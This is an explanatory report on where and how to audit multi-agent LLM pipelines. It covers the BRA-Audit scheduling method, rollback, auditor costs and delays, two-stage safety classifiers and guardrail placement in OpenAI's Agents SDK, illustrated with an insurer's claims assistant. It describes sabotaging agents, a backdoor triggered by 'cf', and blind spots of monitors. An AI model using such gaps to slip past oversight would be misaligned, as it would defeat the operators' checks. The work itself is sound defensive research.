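BRA-Audit records a run as a *dependency graph*. Each message, tool result or retrieved document is a node, with a link to every node that uses it. Each new round creates new nodes, so the graph has no loops, even if two agents keep replying to each other.

After each round, BRA-Audit plans the audits for the next one. The operator sets an audit ratio, and the budget is that ratio times the number of candidate nodes, rounded down. A ratio of 0.4 allows four audits among ten candidates. Among four candidates, a ratio of 0.4 allows one audit and a ratio of 0.2 allows none.

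BRA-Audit then gives each node a weight:

weight = audit gap × (1 + number of later nodes that depend on it).

The *audit gap* is the number of rounds from the last audit of the agent that produced the node to the round BRA-Audit is planning, so an agent audited in the round just finished has a gap of 1. The later nodes include those that depend on the node only indirectly.

The *unchecked context* of a node is the node itself plus all the earlier work that reaches it without passing an audit point. To find it, BRA-Audit traces back from the node along every link and stops each branch at the first audit point. If a piece of earlier work reaches the node by two routes and only one has an audit point, that work stays in the context.

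The objective, *J*, adds up the weights in every node's unchecked context:

*J*(*S*) = Σ*ᵥ* Σ*ᵤ* *w*(*u*), with *u* in the unchecked context of *v*,

where *S* is the set of audit points and *w*(*u*) is the weight of node *u*. Early work that nobody audits raises *J* repeatedly, because it appears in the context of every node that builds on it.

BRA-Audit searches for the audit points that make *J* as small as the budget allows. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since there are 125,970 ways to place eight audits among 20 candidates. BRA-Audit therefore uses a *greedy* method, which picks the candidate that lowers *J* the most, recalculates, and repeats until the budget runs out.

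### A chain of four steps

Suppose four agents work in sequence, each using the previous one's output, and every audit gap is 1. Three later steps depend on step 1, so its weight is 1 × (1 + 3) = 4. With no audits, *J* is 30, the sum of the fourth column.

| Step | Weight | Unchecked context | Total weight in context | Fall in *J* if audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Step 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | Steps 1–2 | 7 | 14 |
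| 3 | 2 | Steps 1–3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | Steps 1–4 | 10 | 0 |

BRA-Audit would choose step 2, because an audit there removes steps 1 and 2, with a combined weight of 7, from the contexts of steps 3 and 4, which lowers *J* by 14. An audit of step 1 would lower *J* by 12, by removing a weight of 4 from three contexts, and an audit of step 3 would lower it by 9, by removing a weight of 9 from one context.

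With step 2 chosen, *J* is 16, and auditing any other candidate would lower it by less than before. An audit of step 1 would now lower *J* by 4 and an audit of step 3 by 2, so a second audit would go to step 1.

The audit gaps change the choice from round to round. The next table assumes one audit per round and treats each round as a new chain.

| Round | Audit gaps, steps 1–4 | Fall in *J*, steps 1–4 | Choice |
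|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12, 14, 9, 0 | Step 2 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 24, 22, 15, 0 | Step 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 12, 20, 16, 0 | Step 2 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 4, 4 | 24, 22, 19, 0 | Step 1 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 5, 5 | 12, 20, 20, 0 | Step 2 or 3 |

Step 3 doesn't catch up until the fifth round, partly because BRA-Audit resets the gap only for the agent at the audit point. In round 1, the auditor at step 2 also reads step 1's output, but step 1's gap keeps growing, and step 1 still gets the next audit.

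### Why the last step needs a separate rule

Step 4 scores zero in every round because an audit only shortens the contexts of later steps, and no step follows step 4. *J* measures how much unaudited work later steps inherit, not whether an auditor ever reads a given step. With two audits, the objective alone would choose steps 2 and 1, leaving steps 3 and 4, which include the response, unaudited.

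In the last round, BRA-Audit therefore always audits the agent that produces the final result, and this audit counts toward the budget. With two audits, the method now selects step 4 and then step 2, so one auditor reads steps 1 and 2, the other reads steps 3 and 4, and every step is read. Earlier rounds don't need this rule, because agents in the next round build on the result and a later auditor can trace back to it.

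The compulsory audit isn't enough by itself either. A single auditor at step 4 would have to read all four steps, and if it found a fault, the pipeline would have to restart from the beginning. The objective divides the run into shorter pieces, and the compulsory audit ensures that an auditor reads the last one.

A simple error model shows what goes wrong without a final check. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, assume that each step spoils its own output with probability *g*, and that a check catches an error in the step's input with probability *ρ*. If a share *m* of inputs is wrong, the share of wrong outputs is

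*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *ρ*)*m*.

If *g* is 10% and there are no checks, 41% of outputs are wrong after five steps and 93% after 25. Checks that catch 60% of inherited errors keep the share of wrong outputs at about 16%, however long the chain gets. Even perfect checks leave 10% of final outputs wrong, because they cover only what each step receives, so the last step's output is never checked.

### Branches in the claims assistant

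Some results in the claims assistant reach the letter by several routes, so it isn't a simple chain. It also runs each step only once, so there is no previous round to plan from. The insurer could adapt BRA-Audit by using the graph of an earlier claim and counting claims instead of rounds.

If each step has the inputs listed for the Lisbon claim earlier and every gap is 1, *J* is 91.

| Step | Weight | Fall in *J* if audited |
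|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator splits the request | 6 | 30 |
| Customer-records agent finds the policy | 5 | 20 |
| Policy-terms agent finds the rule | 4 | 27 |
| Calculation agent works out and orders the payment | 3 | 6 |
| Letter-writing agent drafts the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Orchestrator merges the results | 1 | 0 |

With three audits, the insurer would check the merge (which is compulsory), the delegation and the policy-terms agent. Sherlock's rule would have used the third audit on the draft letter. Auditing the calculation agent would help little here because the policy rule also goes directly to the letter-writing agent and the merge. The payment order is again unchecked because *J* doesn't include whether the insurer can undo an action.

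This schedule also narrows what the final auditor reads. The auditor traces back from the merge through the draft and the calculation but stops at the policy-terms agent, whose output now counts as trusted. It therefore doesn't read the customer-records agent's return, which comes earlier. In the canceled-trip claim, that return showed the lapse that the letter left out, so the final auditor would probably miss the mistake. The auditor at the policy-terms agent would have seen the lapse, but before there was a letter to compare it with. An insurer that uses BRA-Audit should still give the final auditor every sub-agent's return, even if this uses more tokens.

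### Rollback to the last trusted point

If an auditor approves everything between the previous audit points and its own, its node becomes a *trusted audit point* for the rest of the round. If it finds a fault, BRA-Audit blocks the output, discards the affected work, reruns that part of the pipeline and audits it again. In the four-step chain with audits at steps 2 and 4, if the audit at step 4 finds a fault, BRA-Audit reruns only steps 3 and 4. With a final audit alone, it would rerun all four.

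How far an audited response can be trusted depends on how reliably its auditor catches errors. Suppose the policy-terms agent returns the wrong excess and its auditor misses the error. If the final auditor rejects the letter, the pipeline reruns the calculation and the draft with the same wrong excess, and the new letter has the same fault. After a second rejection, the insurer should go back past the trusted point.

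How far apart should the audit points be? *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives an answer for a chain in which a failed check reruns everything since the last one. The best interval is roughly

*k* = √(*cM*),

where *c* is the cost of a check, measured in steps, and *M* is the average number of steps between errors. If a check costs as much as one step and an error occurs every 25 steps, the operator should check about every five steps. This applies when part of a check's cost is fixed, such as the tokens for the auditor's instructions. If the cost were purely proportional to the amount of work checked, it would be best to check every step.

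Rerunning steps is riskier when they act on the outside world. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only with evidence that the action never ran, that repeating it has no further effect, or that the receiving system discards duplicates. After a rollback, an agent may write a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. In one demonstration the paper cites, such a recovery led to a double payment. If the calculation agent might rerun, the insurer's own software should attach a fixed claim number to each payment order so that the bank can reject duplicates.

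Restoring agents to an earlier state can cause problems other than repeated payments. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) identifies five recurring kinds of failure in systems that do this, and concludes that restoring the state correctly does not guarantee a secure recovery.

### Results with corrupted agents

The experiments in *BRA-Audit* use three sets of tasks. In AgentsNet, groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents solve coordination problems, such as electing a leader, by sending messages to their neighbors. For BBH, the researchers turned 150 difficult reasoning questions into multi-agent tasks. In the Research tasks, agents develop research ideas together, and the score combines ratings for innovation, safety and feasibility. The researchers told 20% of the agents to make the task fail by inserting false claims, misleading evidence or corrupted results.

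BRA-Audit was compared with five other methods, including two designed for multi-agent systems. *PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) has two agents answer the same question and check whether each other's reasoning supports the answer given. It is designed to detect a *backdoor*, a hidden instruction that makes an agent misbehave when it sees a trigger. In the paper's tests, a poisoned agent chose answer C whenever a multiple-choice question contained "cf", and the method caught 75% to 96% of these cases. *TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assigns a separate monitoring agent to each of 20 risks, such as prompt injection or one agent impersonating another. The monitors read the record of the run in parallel and use a shared system for verdicts.

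The other three are GuardAgent, which turns safety requirements into executable checks; AuditAgent, which is adapted from the method of Yang and colleagues described earlier; and multi-agent debate, in which agents criticize each other's answers over several rounds. The table shows each score, followed by the number of tokens (in thousands) in brackets.

| Method | AgentsNet | BBH | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
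| No corruption, no audit | 0.816 (26.7) | 0.920 (5.4) | 0.897 (23.0) |
| Corruption, no audit | 0.441 (39.5) | 0.393 (6.8) | 0.377 (29.1) |
| GuardAgent | 0.574 (42.8) | 0.520 (7.3) | 0.588 (30.8) |
| AuditAgent | 0.714 (48.4) | 0.807 (7.5) | 0.730 (32.4) |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 (55.0) | 0.860 (8.3) | 0.808 (37.9) |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 (54.5) | 0.860 (8.2) | 0.902 (38.5) |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 (65.8) | 0.887 (10.1) | 0.908 (47.3) |
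| Multi-agent debate | 0.866 (76.1) | 0.933 (13.8) | 0.925 (60.5) |

BRA-Audit brought two of the three scores back to about the level of a system without corrupted agents. Within the AgentsNet average, leader election stayed below that level (0.519 against 0.593), while matching, in which agents form pairs, rose above it (0.792 against 0.694). On BBH, BRA-Audit got 129 of the 150 questions right, four fewer than PeerGuard.

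The abstract reports that BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and debate, the two methods that used the most tokens. TrinityGuard used about as many tokens as BRA-Audit and matched its score on BBH, but did worse on the other two sets. PeerGuard may also be at a disadvantage, since its designers tested it mainly on pairs of agents answering multiple-choice questions.

With GPT-5 instead of Qwen3-235B, BRA-Audit scored higher on AgentsNet (0.855) but used 76.2K tokens, about as many as debate used with Qwen.

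When under attack on AgentsNet, BRA-Audit used about twice as many tokens as an unaudited system without corrupted agents. Some of those tokens went to repairing damage that most real runs wouldn't have. The paper's main text reports token use for audited runs only under attack, so it is unclear how many tokens auditing adds to a normal run.

### More audits, fewer reruns

The budget study varies the audit ratio on BBH and Research. All token figures are in thousands.

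| Audit ratio | BBH score | Research score | BBH audits | Research audits | BBH rollback | Research rollback | BBH total | Research total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.74 | 2.24 | 2.84 | 13.14 | 6.90 | 33.2 |
| 0.4, random placement | 0.820 | 0.821 | 2.14 | 5.43 | 1.76 | 9.13 | 8.01 | 37.4 |
| 0.4, BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 0.902 | 2.09 | 5.82 | 1.81 | 9.38 | 8.18 | 38.5 |
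| 0.6 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 3.91 | 9.11 | 1.35 | 7.17 | 9.57 | 42.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 5.57 | 11.13 | 0.94 | 5.64 | 11.31 | 46.8 |

As the ratio rises, the auditors use more tokens and the reruns use fewer, because audits catch faults sooner. On Research, raising the ratio from 0.2 to 0.4 added 3.58K tokens of auditing and saved 3.76K tokens of reruns. All the other increases in the ratio added more tokens in audits than they saved in reruns. On BBH, raising the ratio from 0.2 to 1.0 added 4.83K tokens of auditing and saved 1.90K tokens of reruns. Total use rose by more than the 2.93K difference, so something besides audits and reruns must also have used more tokens.

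Most of the improvement in scores came between 0.2 and 0.4. Above 0.4, the BBH score rose another 3.3 points with 38% more tokens, and the Research score barely rose.

With the same ratio of 0.4, BRA-Audit beat random placement by 4 points (six questions) on BBH and by 8 points on Research. The compulsory final audit may account for some of this advantage, if random placement sometimes left it out. In a separate test on AgentsNet, removing either part of the weight lowered the overall score, from 0.821 to 0.758 without the audit gap and to 0.793 without the count of dependent nodes.

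More audits also raise more false alarms. In runs without corrupted agents, auditors raised none at an audit ratio of 0.2. At 0.4, they wrongly flagged 4.67% of BBH runs and 6% of Research runs, and at full auditing, 12% and 16%. At the BBH rates, an insurer with 980 correct letters in every 1,000 would needlessly roll back about 46 of them at a ratio of 0.4 and about 118 if it audited everything.

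These results come from a single preprint, and nobody seems to have replicated them yet. The corruption is also artificial, and an agent instructed to sabotage a task probably makes more frequent and more damaging mistakes than one that occasionally misreads a policy. If an insurer's pipeline has fewer faults to repair, its best audit ratio could well be below 0.4.

### Checking at every handoff or only at the end

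*BRA-Audit* argues that a final audit alone works poorly because the auditor has to read a long trace and any failure means a large rollback. Its main experiments don't include a system with only a final audit, so they don't measure how much worse that would be.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) compares checking after every agent except the last with checking only at the end. In the pipeline it tests, one agent extracts figures from company filings, a second calculates changes and ratios, a third writes a report and a fourth reviews it. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output, then used a fixed check to compare the numbers in the text with reference values.

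| Check | Planted numbers left in the final report |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| At the end only | 58.4% |
| At every handoff | 16.2% |

The paper concludes that the timing of checks matters more than whether a system checks at all, but the checks it compares differed in more than timing. The checks at the handoffs could send corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only flag errors. Flagging alone can't lower the number of errors in the report, so the 2.3-point improvement with the final check is probably variation between runs.

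In another experiment, a similar number check flagged 91.9% of the planted errors in the first agent's output and 67.1% in the final report. A final audit that used this check and could return the report for correction might have removed many of them. A GPT-4o judge without access to the filings flagged 72.0% in the first output and 50.9% in the final report. Part of each drop may be harmless, because agents sometimes leave a wrong number out of the next version.

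The first handoff check caught 75.4% of the planted numbers, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar take this as a reason to spend money on the first check and skip the third. But these percentages seem to be shares of all 346 errors, and only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text when the third check ran. If everything it flagged was one of those, it caught about 43% of them. The first check also had an advantage because every error was introduced just before it. It couldn't have caught a mistake made later by the agent that wrote the report.

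Only one of the handoff checks' 266 interventions was a false alarm. But in 87 of the interventions, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one, which left a gap in the report. An insurer that checks the excess against its policy database should therefore pass the correct amount to the next agent along with the rejection.

### Other ways to choose audit points

BRA-Audit chooses where to audit without using what the agents have written. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) does use that content, though for a single coding agent. A small model scores each action before the agent takes it. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the small model picks one.

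With the coding model MiniMax-M2.7, this raised the share of solved tasks from 75.47% to 77.20% and cost 9% more than no check. The agent generated alternatives at only 3.43% of steps. The gain is modest compared with the variation between runs, and the 9% excludes the cost of running the small model that scores every step.

In a pilot with the same coding model, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks when alternatives were compared at every step, at 2.32 times the cost of no check. It solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost when alternatives were compared only at steps where it was finishing its work. Checks at fixed intervals didn't bring the same benefit. An operator could keep scheduled audits and add an unscheduled one whenever a sub-agent's return gets a low score on a measure that takes little compute.

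*AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) chooses which outputs to monitor so that someone can later work out where a fault began. The method estimates how a fault at each stage would show up in later outputs, then picks the set of outputs that best tells the possible sources apart. It scores each set by adding up what each output reveals about each source and taking the logarithm of the resulting matrix's determinant.

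Suppose outputs A and B each provide 4 units of information about a fault in the policy search, and output C provides 1 unit about a fault in the calculation. The method adds a small constant, here 1, to the total for each source and multiplies the results. A and B together score (4 + 4 + 1) × 1 = 9, while A and C score (4 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 10. The method picks A and C because B mostly repeats A, even though B alone is more informative than C.

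On failures from Magentic-One, monitoring 10% of the stages was as effective at locating faults as monitoring all of them, but a tool-use benchmark needed broader coverage. In a third dataset, hiding the output of either of two agents made the diagnosis more accurate, so extra monitoring can make it less accurate. The method is meant for finding causes after a failure, and even its best version identified the right step in only 39.3% of the Magentic-One cases. BRA-Audit's schedule is more useful to an insurer that wants to stop a bad letter.

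BRA-Audit also treats every audit as equally expensive, but an operator can often choose between a cheap check and a better one. In the model by Anand and Singh, the better check is worth it if its extra cost is no more than

*λ*(1 − *g*)*μ*Δ*ρ*,

where *λ* is the loss from an error, *g* is the chance that the step spoils its own output, *μ* is the share of inputs that are wrong, and Δ*ρ* is the improvement in the catch rate. If a wrong letter costs the insurer €100, the step fails 10% of the time, 5% of its inputs are wrong and the better check catches 20 percentage points more of them, the insurer should pay up to 90 cents extra.

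The best choice of check can change during a run if the cheap check relies on a tool that sometimes fails silently. For example, an auditor that looks up policies with the same search tool as the policy-terms agent will be wrong whenever the tool is. Anand and Singh simulated a system that switches to an independent check when it detects signs of such a failure. Errors fell to 13.7%, from 18.3% with the best fixed mix of checks at the same cost. The improvement disappeared when the signs were uninformative. The researchers chose the simulated costs and catch rates themselves, so an operator would need to measure its own before relying on the switching rule.

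## What does auditing every response cost, and how can the cost be cut?

Besides using tokens, an audit delays the response, takes up people's time whenever it flags something, and can make the agents do extra work.

### The auditor's tokens and the agents' extra work

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, counted the auditor's tokens separately from the agent's. They ran five models on 389 office tasks, such as answering a colleague's message, in a test environment with working email, chat and calendar software. The software's records included private facts that the agent shouldn't pass on. Whenever the agent read records, an auditor running on GPT-5.4 listed the personal information in them and could add brief advice to the agent's context. Before the agent sent or posted anything, the auditor checked the draft against the list and could pass it, require vaguer wording or block it.

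On average across the five models, auditing cut the share of tasks with a leak from 46.8% to 17.8%. A general instruction to protect privacy cut it only to 43.0%. The agents stayed about as helpful, scoring 2.59 out of 3 with the audit and 2.60 without it. The table shows the average number of tokens per task.

| | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, input | 35,500 | 56,800 |
| Agent, output | 1,500 | 1,700 |
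| Auditor, input | 0 | 8,100 |
| Auditor, output | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | 37,000 | 76,600 |

Total token use roughly doubled, but the auditor accounted for only 24% of it (23% to 24% across three versions of the privacy rules). More than half of the increase came from the agent, mainly because the auditor's list and notes gave the agent more text to read at later steps. An operator that budgeted only for the auditor's tokens would miss the agent's extra use. The auditor's share depends on the design. In Wang, Xiong and colleagues' system for checking messages between agents, the auditor used about half of all tokens.

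The auditor's share of the bill can also be larger than its share of the tokens, because it writes a lot and output tokens cost more than input tokens. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, one of Wang and Zhang's tasks would cost about 22 cents without the audit and 62 cents with it, and the auditor would account for 47% of the 62 cents. Input that the provider has already processed and stored costs a tenth of the usual input price on the same list. Reusing stored input would lower both bills but save little on the auditor, because most of the auditor's cost is output.

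Giving the auditor less to read also cuts cost by a smaller percentage than it cuts tokens if the auditor then writes more. Yang and colleagues showed one auditor only the points of disagreement, and it used 45% fewer tokens than the judge given the full trace. But it wrote 105 tokens per problem, compared with the judge's 64, so at these prices it would be only 31% cheaper.

Wang and Zhang audited the outgoing messages of single agents, so the balance of costs could differ in a pipeline with several agents. Language models judged which messages leaked protected facts, and no human has checked those verdicts. The auditor could not catch some of the remaining leaks because its list covered only 70.5% of the protected facts the agents had read.

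Rejections also create work. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) added a planner and a verifier to two small open-weight models doing customer-service tasks, which multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. Some of that increase came from the planner, not from auditing. With one model on airline tasks, the average run used 130,000 tokens, but one run in twenty used 355,000 or more.

A limit on retries can contain this without losing much. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, only 28 runs reached the limit of three rejections in a row. The verifier gave the same reason each time, and just one of those runs succeeded. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar limit in a coding agent, which stops and asks the user after three consecutive denials or 20 in total.

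Auditing sometimes adds expense without improving accuracy. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) tested models that remove patients' identifying details from medical notes. Adding a more expensive model as an auditor raised the cost per note from $0.009 to about $0.053 but did not improve on the best single pass in F1, a score that penalizes both missed details and wrong removals.

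### Delay

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) keeps costs down by auditing only the tool calls that change something, such as a booking or a refund. The auditor reads the conversation and the company's policy, then either approves the call or returns a list of what is missing to the agent. The table shows the cost of 200 airline customer-service runs and the average time per run, with the same model as agent and auditor.

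| Model | Cost, no audit | Cost, audit | Time, no audit | Time, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $10.83 | $13.08 | 32.4 s | 45.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $47.07 | $50.26 | 38.7 s | 57.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $18.48 | $19.86 | 67.5 s | 112.3 s |

The audit raised costs by 7% to 21% and running time by 40% to 66%. With GPT-5.4, it also raised the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts from 46% to 58%. A smaller auditor, GPT-5.4-mini, raised that share to 52%, half the improvement, and added almost no time, for a total of 32.8 seconds per run.

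Delay can matter more than price in a pipeline with many audit points. In *AgentForesight* (2026), an audit by DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about 0.3 cents and took 25.8 seconds, while a small model trained for the job took 1.0 second on the researchers' own hardware. If the insurer audited all sixteen points in the Lisbon claim one after another with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would pay about 5 cents and wait nearly seven minutes. With the small model, it would wait about 16 seconds. Speculative execution could hide some of the delay at earlier steps.

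### People's time

The auditor in the earlier example raised 650 alarms per 10,000 letters, of which 490 were false. A claims handler who needs five minutes per alarm would spend 54 hours on them, including 41 hours on letters that were already correct.

A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may also stop reading them carefully. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, and over time many pay less attention to what they are approving. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the 93% doesn't show how many bad actions people let through. But it is a reason to treat reviewers' attention as limited, and not to assume that a person will catch every problem the auditor flags.

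### A cheap screen before the full audit

Most responses are fine, so an operator can reduce all of these costs by running a cheap screen on every response and a full audit only on the ones it flags. Suppose 2% of the insurer's 10,000 letters are wrong, and the screen flags 95% of the wrong letters and 10% of the correct ones. The full auditor then receives 190 wrong letters and 980 correct ones, or 11.7% of the total. If it detects 85% of the wrong letters it receives, the two stages together catch about 81% of all the wrong letters.

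The next table compares this with fully auditing every letter and with fully auditing a random 5% of letters. It assumes that the full auditor also flags 5% of the correct letters it sees.

| Method | Full audits | Wrong letters caught (of 200) | Correct letters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit of every letter | 10,000 | 170 | 490 |
| Screen, then full audit | 1,170 | about 162 | 49 |
| Full audit of a random 5% | 500 | 8 or 9 | about 25 |

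If the screen costs a tenth as much as a full audit, the two-stage method costs about 22% as much as auditing every letter in full. It also leaves reviewers with about 211 flags instead of 660.

These figures assume, perhaps wrongly, that the full auditor is as accurate on the letters the screen sends it as on letters in general. If the full auditor would have missed the same ten wrong letters that the screen misses, the total stays at 85%. If it would have caught all ten, the total falls to 80%. Either way, the two stages can't catch more wrong letters than the screen flags, so the operator should set the screen to flag too much rather than too little.

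Anthropic's measurements of its two-stage classifier for Claude Code show a similar trade-off. The first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict on each action, and the second reasons about the actions that the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls, adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, because it cleared some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

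*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that needs much less computing. It screens conversations with Claude for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a *probe*, a small calculation on the model's internal state as it writes, which adds almost no computing. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system needed 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

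The improvement in the refusal rate is harder to judge. The paper compares the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% published for the previous generation, but its own table lists 0.073% for that generation.

An insurer probably couldn't copy this design, because a probe needs access to the model's internal state, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. A wrong excess is also harder to spot than a request for help with a weapon, because the auditor has to check it against the policy. The insurer could instead screen with fixed rules or a small model, if the screen is cheap enough. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, the first-stage model cost about a third as much per use as the second, but it made up 77% of the total cost because only about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

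*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variation with two thresholds. The probe's score settles the clear cases, and only responses with uncertain scores go to the more expensive model. This avoids full audits of obviously bad responses, but if the probe gives a wrong score outside the uncertain range, nothing corrects it.

### What a random sample can do

Suppose an insurer audits a random 5% of 1,000 letters, 20 of which are wrong. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong letter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the insurer would probably learn that something was wrong. But on average the sample includes only one of the 20, so even with a perfect auditor, about 19 customers would still get a wrong letter.

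Sampling is better suited to estimating an error rate. If reviewers check 500 random letters and find 10 wrong, the true rate is probably between 1.1% and 3.6%. The precision depends almost entirely on the number of letters reviewed, so a large insurer needs hardly any more reviews than a small one.

An insurer that audits every letter still needs to check a random sample of the letters that pass, because the auditor's flags don't show what it missed. In the two-stage example, about 38 of the roughly 9,800 letters that pass are wrong, so a sample of 500 would include about two of them. That is enough to notice if the auditor gets much worse, but not to measure small changes.

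### When to audit only the risky responses

Auditing the riskiest responses protects more customers than auditing a random sample, if the operator can tell in advance which responses could do harm. Claude Code, for example, runs no classifier on actions that only read files, or on edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and reverse.

Auditing only some responses is defensible when mistakes in the unaudited group are minor or easy to undo. The insurer could skip the full audit for letters that only confirm that a claim has arrived. It should select these letters by a fixed rule, not by the agent's own confidence, because an agent that has misread the policy may be just as confident as one that hasn't. The insurer should also keep auditing a random sample of the skipped letters, in case they are riskier than it thought.

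The rule has to cover promises as well as actions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separately check a refund the agent promises without making a tool call. In the canceled-trip claim, a rule that covered only payment orders would miss a letter promising €1,400 if no agent had ordered the payment yet. A better rule would select every letter that mentions a sum of money or a decision on a claim.

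### Holding the response, checking it as it streams, or correcting it later

If the operator holds the response until the audit is finished, only the errors the auditor misses reach the customer. Any payment also has to wait for the audit result.

Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the total time when a classifier checks a response once at the end or sentence by sentence. In the formulas, *N* is the number of tokens in the response, *v* the number of tokens the model writes per second, *M* the number of sentences and *D* the time per check. The average response in the paper has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check takes 36 milliseconds. The table assumes the model writes 50 tokens per second. It also shows the results for an 8-second check, which is about as long as a typical GPT-5.4 check took in Kang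 and colleagues' test.

| When the check runs | Total time | 36 ms per check | 8 s per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | *N*/*v* + *D* | 3.2 s | 11 s |
| After each sentence, while the model waits | *N*/*v* + *MD* | 3.8 s | 131 s |
| While the model writes the next sentence | *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *N*/(*Mv*)) + *D* | 3.2 s | 128 s |

With a fast check, the third method takes no longer in total than a single check at the end, and the customer can see the first sentence after about a quarter of a second. With a slow check, the method takes more than two minutes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) makes the same point about auditors that reason before each verdict, which would have to restart their reasoning at every check.

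Checking a response sentence by sentence misses errors that are visible only in the whole response. Every sentence of the canceled-trip letter could pass, even though the letter omits the fact that the policy had lapsed. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to predict from the first part of a response whether the rest is likely to be harmful. This allows earlier intervention against harmful content, but it probably wouldn't reveal a missing fact.

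A streaming check can run before or after the customer sees the text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a mode that holds each piece of text until it has been scanned, which adds some delay. Microsoft describes a mode for its Azure service that shows text immediately, but warns that users may see harmful passages before the filter reacts. According to *content streaming*, a copy of newer Microsoft documentation, the filter's signal covers up to about 1,000 characters at a time, so a customer could read an entire short letter before the first signal.

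The remaining option is to deliver the response and correct it later, which means every error reaches the recipient first. That may be acceptable for a wrong phone number, which a second message can fix. But a correction can't undo sending a diagnosis to the wrong person, and it may come too late for a customer who has already spent money because of a promise.

Holding is the best choice for the insurer's letters, because a customer waiting for a claim decision is unlikely to notice another ten seconds. In a live chat, the insurer could stream ordinary sentences through a fast screen and hold any reply that states an amount or a decision until it passes a full audit.

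## What do current frameworks and products check by default?

Agent frameworks provide places to attach checks, but the operator usually has to supply the checks and decide where they go. OpenAI's Agents SDK (software development kit) is a code library that runs agents and passes messages between them. According to *Agents*, a copy of its Python reference, a new agent starts with no input or output guardrails. If the travel insurer built its claims assistant on this library and added no checks, it would audit none of the sixteen points in the Lisbon claim.

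### OpenAI's guardrails in the manager pattern

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the scope of each kind of guardrail, as of November 2026:

- An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in the chain.
- An output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output.
- A tool guardrail runs only on the *function tools* it is attached to, which are tools whose code the developer supplies.

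Suppose the insurer attaches an input guardrail and an output guardrail to the orchestrator. They check the customer's message and the finished letter, which are two of the sixteen points, so the €150 payment goes out unchecked. OpenAI tells developers of manager-style pipelines not to rely on these two guardrails alone, and to put a check next to any tool that has a side effect. If the insurer also adds guardrails to the database lookup, the policy search, the calculator, the payment order and the tool that writes to the claim file, it covers seven of the sixteen points.

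That leaves the four delegations, the four returns and the merge. In the manager pattern, the orchestrator calls each sub-agent as a tool. But according to *Guardrails*, a copy of OpenAI's Python documentation from April 2026, the method that turns an agent into a tool doesn't currently offer tool-guardrail options. The insurer could get around this by writing an ordinary function tool that runs the sub-agent. An input guardrail on that tool would check the delegation, and an output guardrail would check the return.

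The sub-agents' own guardrails might also help. When a sub-agent is called as a tool, the library treats the call as a nested run, and the sub-agent could count as both the first and last agent of that run. It's unclear from OpenAI's scope rules whether it does, but the insurer can test this by giving one sub-agent a guardrail that rejects everything and seeing whether the run stops.

Even an output guardrail correctly placed to check the merge would miss the lapsed policy in the canceled-trip claim if it read only the letter. The developer can fix this with the *context object*, a store that the library passes to every tool and guardrail but doesn't add to the model's input. If each tool saves its sub-agent's return there, the output guardrail can compare the letter with the returns.

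### After a handoff

Suppose a triage agent receives each message and hands claims to a claims agent, which replies to the customer directly. When a claim comes in, the triage agent's input guardrail and the claims agent's output guardrail both run. The triage agent's output guardrail doesn't run because another agent writes the reply, and the claims agent's input guardrail doesn't run because that agent isn't the first.

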